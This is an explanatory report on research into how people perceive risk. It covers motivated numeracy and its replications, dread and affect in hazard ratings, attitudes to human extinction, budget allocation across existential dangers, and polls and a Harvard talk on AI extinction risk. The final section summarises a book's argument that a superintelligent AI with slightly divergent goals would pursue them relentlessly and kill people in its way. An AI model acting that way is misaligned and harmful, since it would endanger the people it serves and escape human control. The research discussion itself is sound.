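Participants did not see the last column. Most people notice that 223 is much larger than 75, or that 223 is larger than 107, and conclude that the cream works. But more people used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between proportions. About 75% of the users recovered, compared with 84% of the others, so the right answer is that the cream made rashes worse.

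Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while in the cities without a ban it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban (75%, compared with 84%), although the raw counts make the ban look harmful at first glance. In another version the researchers swapped the headings, so that the raw counts made the ban look effective but the percentages favored the cities without one.

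Kahan and his colleagues predicted that people would do the harder calculation only if they disliked the easy answer. A conservative who sees 223 cities with rising crime has found what he expected and can stop. A liberal has a reason to look again, but will find the right answer only if she is good with numbers. If the headings are swapped, the conservative has a reason to look again instead. Liberals and conservatives who are bad with numbers should both tend to give the easy answer, while those who are good with numbers should disagree more.

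Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate participants did better, and politics made no difference. In the handgun ban version, participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy (three of nine test questions correct) and about 45 points among those with high numeracy (seven correct).

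The 20-point difference between these two gaps is the evidence that ability makes people more partisan. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the real difference could easily be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. A result this uncertain needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Reviewers disagree about how well the motivated numeracy finding has replicated. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, listed four successful replications, including one by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves and one about climate change in Australia. In 2023 another team counted only the Australian study as an independent success, and listed six failures and three mixed results.

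One of the mixed results came from Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. In a preregistered study, researchers commit to an analysis plan before collecting data, so they can't later choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on Kahan's theory, counts this replication as a failure to find the effect. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, list it among studies in which people again did worse on a political problem than on a neutral one. The replication therefore seems to support the general finding that politics interferes with reasoning, but not to clearly support the claim that the interference is worst among numerate people.

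Kahan and Peters had objected that many replications used small convenience samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original authors had agreed was suitable. They kept the numbers from the original table and used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

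People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them almost equally whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of about 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among those above it, although fewer than 500 people would have seen that topic and the contrast could be due to chance. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the original experiment. People do reason worse when they dislike the answer, but the effect does not seem to be larger among more able people.

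The participants in Connor and colleagues' own experiment were closer to highly educated non-specialists. Most of the 746 were British, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. They judged whether a strict immigration policy had reduced radicalisation, and they were also more often right when the correct answer suited their values. Highly numerate participants were no more divided than the rest. The study had less than half the planned number of participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

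Making evidence easier to read may reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation helped only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced the bias substantially. People seem to rely on their politics partly because the problem is hard, and many accept an unwelcome answer once it is clear. This is of limited help with speculative dangers, because specialists disagree about the percentages.

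### Same reasoning, different starting points

Well-informed people disagree more about issues such as climate change than less-informed people do. If ability does not make people more biased, the well-informed may reason in much the same way but start with different prior beliefs and trust different sources.

Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that a new chemical is dangerous. One reads only newspapers that call it dangerous, and the other only newspapers that call it safe. Each considers a report from a trusted newspaper three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. After one report, the first reader is at 75% and the second at 25%. After three reports that they take to be independent, they are at 96% and 4%. The more they read, the further apart they move, even though neither is trying to please anyone. Both have updated correctly given whom they trust, but at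 least one trusts the wrong newspapers.

Priors can also explain some of the mistakes with the handgun table. Suppose a woman thinks there is only a 20% chance that bans reduce crime, and expects a study to find whatever is true. She works through the numbers and concludes that the ban reduced crime. If she knows she gets such problems right only 60% of the time, she should still put the chance that the study favoured the ban at about 27%, and answer that it did not. If she gets them right 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 83%, and she should trust her result. On this account, more numerate people should rely less on their politics, and the gun-control results of Stagnaro and colleagues leaned that way.

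But priors do not seem to explain everything. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants what they already believed about each topic. After allowing for those beliefs, they found that people were still about 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity. Some of this remaining gap could still come from priors, since one or two survey questions may not capture everything a person believes, but the rest looks like motivated reasoning.

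*Politicized climate science*, a national experiment in the United States, tested the two explanations by studying how people's beliefs changed when they saw evidence. It found the usual pattern, in which people who knew more science were more divided by politics. It also found strong motivated reasoning, but science literacy did little to strengthen that reasoning or push people's beliefs further apart. The better-informed participants had presumably moved apart before the experiment began, perhaps through years of reading and listening to different people.

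Science literacy can also help people choose whom to believe. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read a scientific claim that someone else disputed. Only those with greater science literacy took the objection more seriously when it came from an expert in the field or from someone with nothing to gain. Knowledge seems to help when the relevant expertise and interests are easy to see, but it may help less when two people with similar credentials disagree, as they often do about speculative dangers.

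### Seventeen disputed issues

Most research on education and partisanship concerns a few famous disputes, such as climate change, and its findings may not apply to science in general. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2022), in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, therefore asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 topics. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of them, although a separate group had rated all 17 as politically divisive. Only two topics, global warming and whether there are just two sexes, were more than weakly linked to political ideology in both samples.

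Basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of whether people agreed with scientists. Its correlation with agreement across all 17 topics was about 0.36, compared with about −0.15 for conservative ideology. But ideology predicted agreement more strongly than knowledge did on the topics where liberals were more likely to agree with scientists, including global warming and evolution.

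The researchers also measured what they called cognitive sophistication, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, questions about willingness to consider contrary evidence, and a test of whether people found meaningless sentences profound. The table shows how this measure correlated with accepting the scientific position on the four topics that most clearly concern a danger. A positive number means that more sophisticated people were more likely to agree with scientists.

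| Topic | Democrats, first sample | Republicans, first sample | Democrats, second sample | Republicans, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Vaccines are safe | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food is safe | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear power is safe | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Kahan's theory predicts that the two parties will move in opposite directions on divisive issues. In the first sample, this did not clearly happen on any of the 17 topics. In the second, it happened on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang, the topics that earlier researchers had studied most. Nearly half the people in the second sample had failed an attention check, and Pennycook and colleagues kept them in, so it is not obvious which sample to trust. In two further experiments, they told people to judge arguments about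 climate change as partisans would, and more sophisticated people became no more divided.

In both parties, more able people were less afraid of vaccines and modified food, because scientists consider both safe. Ability therefore seems to bring people closer to what scientists think, rather than simply making them more worried or more dismissive. The exceptions are a few issues where party loyalty or religion interferes. Scientists have no settled view of an unprecedented, speculative risk, so the same ability may not move people's judgments in any particular direction.

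### Risks that have no party line

Few risks become political. Kahan and colleagues noted in 2017 that Americans did not divide by party over radiation from mobile phones or the use of antibiotics against bacteria, and they expected people who understand science to judge such questions better than others. Their theory therefore gives little reason to doubt educated people's judgment of a danger such as mirror bacteria, as long as it does not become a partisan issue.

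People may soon divide over a new risk, however. In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Kahan, Donald Braman and colleagues studied a technology that most Americans knew almost nothing about. Participants who received no information judged its risks similarly whatever their values. Those who read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and dangers divided, although no politician had told them which side to take. Hierarchical individualists tended to conclude that nanotechnology was safe, and egalitarian communitarians that it was dangerous. They may have been defending their groups, or they may have judged nanotechnology by what they already thought of industry and older technologies, which would be an ordinary use of prior beliefs.

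In everyday life, people divided in this way over nanotechnology only weakly, if at all. Drummond and Fischhoff found no clear link between political conservatism and opinions of nanotechnology at any level of education. Their survey asked about politics and religion, not the values that Kahan measured, and many respondents had probably never read about the subject. In *Contested science*, a more recent experiment on how people respond to evidence, 8.8% of participants became more extreme in their existing view of nanotechnology, compared with 11.9% for climate change. Nearly all of those who became more extreme about nanotechnology had begun with a strong belief in its benefits, while those who became more extreme about climate change came from both sides.

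Neither party took up nanotechnology as a cause, which may matter more than how people first react to a paragraph about it. Pennycook and colleagues describe how conservative think tanks and politicians made global warming a political issue before ordinary people adopted their side's positions. An editor who wants to know whether a new danger is likely to divide her readers should therefore check whether politicians have begun to disagree about it.

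Even when a new danger becomes political, people may still read evidence about it fairly. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Americans tables of numbers about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply about these topics publicly, but they read the tables about equally well, whichever side the results supported. They may have disagreed more because they trusted different people, or valued freedom and safety differently, than because they couldn't accept unwelcome figures.

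Republicans and Democrats in the United States were about equally concerned about artificial intelligence in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans were more likely to trust the government to regulate AI well, but this may be because a Republican was president and people often trust a government more when their own party runs it. The question about concern covered any worry, from lost jobs to false information, so people who agreed on it may have disagreed about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

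Educated people care about the approval of their colleagues as well as that of their political party. A professor whose department considers a warning silly has the same reason to dismiss it as the refinery worker has to dismiss climate change, even if no politician has ever mentioned it. Kahan's theory should apply to her too, but these experiments grouped people by their politics, values or religion, not by profession. Academics and journalists plausibly protect the views of their professions in this way, but the evidence on political groups gives no reason to think that the cleverest of them do it most.

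## Surveys of which dangers people fear

Most people fear some dangers more than others that kill far more people. Party and profession can explain why two people disagree about a danger, but not why most people share this pattern. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study the pattern by asking people in Oregon to rate long lists of hazards. Their method became the standard way to measure public fear.

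### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how four groups judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Three groups were laypeople: college students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a business club. The fourth group was 15 professionals in risk assessment. Participants gave the item they considered least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.

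The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts were more worried than the others about X-rays, surgery and swimming. The experts' scores followed the number of people each item kills in a year so closely that they seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's scores were only moderately related to annual deaths.

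To find out what else laypeople had in mind, the researchers asked all four groups to rate the same items on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose the risk, whether scientists understand it, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and a statistical technique called factor analysis reduced the nine characteristics to two dimensions, which researchers usually call dread and unfamiliarity. People expect a dreaded hazard to be fatal, and it could kill many at once. An unfamiliar hazard is new and poorly understood, and its harm may appear only after a delay. The groups rated food colouring as unfamiliar but not dreaded, and put nuclear power at or near the bad end of nearly every scale.

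The League's and the students' average risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and deadliness, together with their own guesses about deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one. The experts' scores had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

This does not make the laypeople irrational. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another kills 10,000 people once a century. They rank equally by average annual deaths, but a person may reasonably think the second is worse because it could destroy a whole town. Laypeople did expect nuclear disasters to be enormous, and more than a quarter of respondents thought a disastrous year would bring at least 100,000 deaths. An official reactor safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. But that figure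 left out later cancer deaths, and no large accident had yet tested either estimate.

The experts included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, who knew no more about surgery or reactors than many other educated people but had more practice in assessing risks. Their habit of counting deaths works well for swimming, but it gives a risk of zero for a catastrophe that has never happened, unless they also count possible deaths.

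A similar gap between experts and the public appeared in the 1980s. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, near the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon may arouse less dread than a factory's waste because it seeps into people's homes without anyone putting it there.

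The two dimensions have held up fairly well. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the first study almost forty years later with a diverse group of Americans and found much the same pattern (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). But most of this research compares group averages, which can fit a theory far better than individuals do. To analyse each person's answers, Sokolowska and Rey had every participant rate both the risks and the benefits of 24 activities (*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, 2025). They also updated the list to include current concerns.

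Mirror bacteria would presumably score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity, but people who hear about them won't necessarily be afraid. Everyone in these surveys knew that nuclear power stations existed, whereas someone who hears about mirror bacteria must first decide whether the danger is real. Unfamiliarity may make a danger harder to believe in but more frightening to those who do believe in it. If so, small differences in how strongly people believe a warning could produce large differences in how much they worry.

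### Judging risk by feeling

People may use feelings such as dread to judge much more than how frightening something is. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall good or bad feeling about it. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

It would explain why, in earlier surveys, people who think a technology is very risky usually think it has little benefit. This pattern is odd because useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so risk and benefit should go together to some extent.

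In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 hazards. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcohol, it was −0.71 among the hurried students and close to zero among the others. This supports the idea that people rely on feeling when they have little time to think, although the groups were small.

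In a second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage mentioned only risks or only benefits. Students who read about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits.

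*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the quality that the passage had not discussed.

| What the passage said | Rating it did not discuss | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
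| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four passages had the predicted effect. The exception was the passage saying that a technology had little benefit, which did not lead people to judge the technology riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may arouse more feeling than information about benefits.

The replication makes it very likely that the effect is real, but it doesn't prove that feelings cause it. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither experiment measured whether people's feelings changed first. Participants may have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Or they may have reasoned that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and therefore more useful.

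Whatever the cause, people who let their judgment of a new technology's risks stand in for their judgment of its benefits, or the reverse, will underestimate how difficult some decisions are. Someone deciding whether scientists should make mirror ribosomes needs to weigh possible medicines against a possible catastrophe. If the warning about the catastrophe also makes the medicines seem less valuable, the decision will look easier than it is. The same can happen to an enthusiast whose liking for the medicines makes the danger seem smaller.

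### Trust, and the men who feared least

A person who knows little about a technology can also judge its risks by whether they trust the people in charge of it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested this in 2000 by asking 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities responsible. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities saw lower risks and greater benefits, but trust made no clear difference when people knew a lot.

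Almost nobody knows much about an unprecedented danger, so this result suggests that trust should matter a lot. But whether trust calms or worries people will depend on who gives the warning. Trust in regulators makes people calmer if the regulators say they have a technology under control, but it should make them more worried if the regulators raise the alarm.

The result comes from a small sample and relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, attempted a direct replication and also considered whether people's control over a danger and its timing play a part. Until researchers agree on when trust matters most, it is safer to conclude only that people who trust the authorities tend to see less risk in what those authorities manage.

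Trust also helps to describe the people who worry least. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey in which 1,512 Americans rated 25 environmental and health hazards. White men gave lower ratings than white women or people of other races. This difference came entirely from about 30% of the white men, who rated most of the risks very low.

The men in this group had higher incomes than the rest of the sample, were more conservative, and put more trust in institutions and experts. They also had more education, with about 43% holding a college degree, compared with 26% of the other respondents. This is one of the few findings that link education to a calm view of risk in general. In 1994, many American editors, judges and senior officials would have fitted this description.

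This finding does not show that education made these men calm. More than half of them had no degree, and many graduates were in the more worried group. Higher income, conservative politics or trust in institutions could each explain the difference. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that such men see less risk because they help to create and run the technologies, and benefit from them. The men may also have been right about some of the 25 hazards, since experts rated several technologies as safer than the public did. Their calm would be most misleading about a danger that the institutions they trust have not yet examined.

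### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Most of the hazards in these surveys kill people one at a time or in the hundreds. For human extinction, researchers have to ask both how likely people think it is and how bad it would be. Some scholars who work on existential risk consider extinction far worse than any catastrophe that leaves survivors, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. People who don't share this view may agree with these scholars about the danger and still give it less priority.

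Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this question with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which has three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

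Most people ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as worse, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. With today's population, the first difference is about 6.4 billion deaths and the second another 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only those deaths should choose the first difference, so people who choose the second must care about something else that extinction would destroy. The researchers describe them as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

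Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from the lesser disaster and have a long future. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

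| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend not to think about the distant future unless someone mentions it. Responses to the zebra version support the first point, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so pay more attention to the loss of the species. The sterility version had a clear effect only in Britain. Responses to the version with a reminder about the distant future support the second point, although the reminder also hinted at which answer the researchers had in mind.

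The Oxford students are the closest thing in this study to a highly educated group. Of everyone who saw the original version, 24% of the students and 19% of the British public found extinction uniquely bad, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was larger among people who were asked the second question, but the researchers asked it only of those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, which 66% of the students and 83% of the British public had done. In both public samples, people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, perhaps because they thought for longer, or because people who enjoy such puzzles also enjoy Parfit's kind of philosophy.

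A small group of people who considered existential risk the most important cause gave very different answers. Of the 28 who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. So when a specialist in existential risk and a well-read sceptic disagree about what society should do, they may agree about the facts but disagree about the value of people who do not yet exist. More evidence about the danger will not settle that disagreement.

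### A 5% chance and a 30% threshold

Even someone who cares only about people now alive has a strong reason to prevent human extinction if it is at all likely. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely they think extinction is, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% among the Americans and 15% and 40% among the people in China, but the differences between the countries could be due to chance.

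A threshold of 30% is very high for a risk that everyone will die. Suppose a person would make it her top priority to prevent a 10% risk that everyone in a city of one million will die. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so if she counted only deaths, and both risks were equally easy to reduce, she should give the same priority to preventing a risk of extinction of about one in 80,000.

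The answers also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63% of the Americans agreed. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. People may agree that almost any serious problem deserves the highest priority when they are asked about it alone.

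People also don't seem to base their judgments on these percentages. In the sample where 63% agreed that extinction should be the top priority, 71% set the threshold for making it the top priority above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it should not be. At least a third of the participants must have given both answers, because the two figures add up to 134%.

Two experiments tested the connection more directly. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before it became the top priority. This question was meant to make them notice how much more is at stake in extinction. In the second, about half of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. One exercise concerned a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands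 of people. The researchers then told them to answer the remaining questions in the same way.

All participants then rated their preference between spending on preventing extinction and spending on other problems, such as health care and homelessness. The scale ran from −3, a strong preference for the other problems, to +3, a strong preference for preventing extinction.

| Group | Median threshold | Share whose threshold was above their own estimate | Average priority |
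|---|---|---|---|
| No question about a city | 20% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Question about a city first | 9.5% | 63% | 0.64 |
| No training | 22% | 61% | −0.68 |
| Training in expected value | 20% | 77% | −0.69 |

The question about the city halved the threshold but barely changed the priority people gave to extinction. The training changed neither, but it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more people's estimates fell below their own threshold. Coleman and colleagues had expected the opposite. Perhaps practice with unlikely disasters made people more comfortable giving low numbers.

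Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities are probably fairly fixed and do not rest mainly on these probabilities. The first experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The question about the city led only about 12 more people in every 100 to give probabilities that made extinction the top priority. If each of those 12 had raised their priority score by a full point, the average would have risen by 0.12. It rose by 0.10, which can't be distinguished from zero with samples of this size. The result is therefore consistent with the probabilities not mattering, but also with their mattering quite a lot to those 12 people.

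The training provides somewhat better evidence. People who had it gave much lower probabilities, but their priorities did not fall. However, the training also taught them that unlikely disasters can deserve attention, which should have raised their priorities, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The two control groups answered similar questions two months apart, and their average scores differ by 1.22 points, far more than any effect in either experiment. Comparisons within each experiment are still fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how much Americans in general care about extinction.

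The contradictory answers and the training result suggest that many people do not use a probability when they decide how much a catastrophe matters. They may give a percentage only because a researcher asks for one. If so, a specialist who persuades a listener to raise their estimate from 1% to 5% may barely change what the listener will support. It is less clear that this applies to people who use probabilities at work, such as insurers or epidemiologists. The main results do not compare graduates with others.

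People's beliefs about what will end the world may matter more than how likely they think the end is. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, in which about a third of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. This is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of 5% for extinction within a century, unless many of them meant something other than the death of all humans, such as a divine judgment. People who thought that the end was near and that humans would cause it supported more extreme action against global threats, while those who thought that divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Beliefs also varied with age and socioeconomic status. The survey cannot show that the beliefs came before the support for action, since people who already want drastic action on the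 climate may be drawn to the idea that humans are ending the world.

### Why chances of survival multiply

People who decide to act on several existential risks must choose how to divide their money among them. This is harder than dividing money among ordinary problems. A government that fails to reduce road deaths still gains from every life it saves in hospitals. But if humanity survives a pandemic and then dies in a nuclear war, surviving the pandemic only gained it some time. Humanity has to survive every danger, so its chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

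Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, with a 50% chance of surviving the first and a 90% chance of surviving the second. Its chance of surviving both is 45%. Spending a budget of $100 million on either danger would raise the chance of surviving that danger by eight percentage points, and spending half the budget would raise it by four.

| How the money is spent | Chance of surviving the first danger | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
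|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 90% | 45.0% |
| All on the second | 50% | 98% | 49.0% |
| Half on each | 54% | 94% | 50.8% |
| All on the first | 58% | 90% | 52.2% |

The money lowers the risk by eight percentage points wherever it is spent, but it does more good against the greater danger. Reducing that danger helps in the 90% of cases where humanity survives the lesser one, whereas reducing the lesser danger helps in only 50% of cases, because in the rest the greater danger kills everyone anyway.

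Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among any number of independent dangers. For each danger, they divide the present chance of surviving it by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. The money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and if it reaches the next lowest, the two dangers should share the remaining money. In the example, the ratios are 6.25 and 11.25, and the budget is too small to make them equal, so the first danger should get everything.

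Following the rule can lead to spending that looks wasteful. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall survival chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%.

The researchers then asked 2,072 Americans to act as the director of an organisation and divide $100 million among three dangers. Participants sensibly gave more to dangers where money would help more, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little extra to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster made no difference. In a further version, the researchers told participants by what factor the whole budget would multiply each chance of survival, which nearly gave them the answer. Participants did no better, and 59% failed a question checking their attention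 and understanding of the task, compared with about a third in the other versions.

Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete plans, each with its total risk, so that they can see that 52.2% is better than 50.8% without doing the multiplication themselves.

The mistake is serious only for people who believe that humanity is in great danger. Suppose the chances of surviving two dangers are 95% and 99%, and the money can add one percentage point to either. Spending it on the greater danger raises the overall chance of survival to 95.04%, and spending it on the lesser raises it to 95.00%. Someone who shares the median American view that extinction has a 5% chance this century would therefore lose almost nothing by spending where the money reduces risk most.

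Spreading the money evenly across projects makes more sense in real life than in the experiment. Participants knew every probability exactly, and each extra dollar did as much good as the last. A real director would have only rough estimates of the probabilities, and the first few million dollars would probably achieve more than the next few. Both are good reasons to fund several projects at once. Elga and colleagues accept that returns usually diminish, and say researchers should repeat the experiment with policymakers. Their participants came from an online panel, and the main results do not compare people by education, so nobody yet knows whether a minister or senior official would divide the money any better.

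## How educated audiences respond to warnings about AI

Warnings about AI let researchers observe how people react when someone argues at length for one particular danger, which surveys about extinction in general cannot show. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies "grow" modern AI by training it on data rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can be sure what goals it will end up with. In their view, an AI far more intelligent than people, with goals even slightly different from human goals, would pursue them relentlessly and kill anyone who got in the way. They want governments to stop the research everywhere, with air strikes on data centres if necessary.

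### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares made this case to about 180 people at a public lecture at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 45 worked outside universities, about half of them in science. The others included retired people, academics and a few students. The group probably resembles highly educated non-specialists more than most samples do, although nobody asked about their degrees.

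Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose by much more, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but people had to choose between seven ranges, and a few of them crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The results depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

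| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Sensible updating would produce this pattern, because newcomers should move more than people who have already taken the arguments into account. A skilful speaker with a false argument would produce it too. The ten experts are too few to settle the matter. Even if each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none did. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the talk, and people who were surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little.

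People who attend an evening talk on why AI will kill everyone are not typical. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If their opinions did not change on average, the mean rise among everyone who took that survey was about 4.4 points, rather than the 6.4 points among those who answered both.

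The wording probably raised the estimates too. Respondents had to estimate the chance of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who answers 60% may think the actual risk is much lower. If she sees a 50% chance that governments will step in, and thinks this would reduce the risk to 10%, her overall estimate is 35%.

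Soares had an interest in the result because he was measuring the success of his own argument. He and Kestin acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even anonymously. The study also had no comparison group that heard a critic. It is good evidence that an hour of argument can make some educated listeners more worried, but it cannot show how a less willing audience would respond.

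Other surveys suggest that students at the same university were much less receptive. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. The 30-point gap is too large to be chance, but the students were younger than most voters, and different organisations ran the surveys a year apart. Among the 89 people at the talk, 93% agreed before it began. Only four of them were undergraduates, and AI had advanced a great deal by then, but the audience was still unusual.

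### Polls by education

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This concern may be becoming partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed.

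Poll results by education mostly concern AI in general, and they are mixed. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* compares four polls from August 2023 to January 2026 and finds that graduates were more likely than others to say that AI benefits them, although graduates had become less positive over time. Fox News found in April 2026 that women without a college degree were among the voters most hostile to AI, with 60% viewing it unfavourably. But in an earlier poll, Elon University's *Patterns in the poll data*, graduates were more likely than people with a high-school education to expect AI to do more harm than good by 2040 to privacy, elections and civility, among other things. These answers are compatible, since a lawyer may find AI useful at work and still expect it to damage elections. None of these results shows whether graduates are more or less likely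 to believe that AI could kill everyone.

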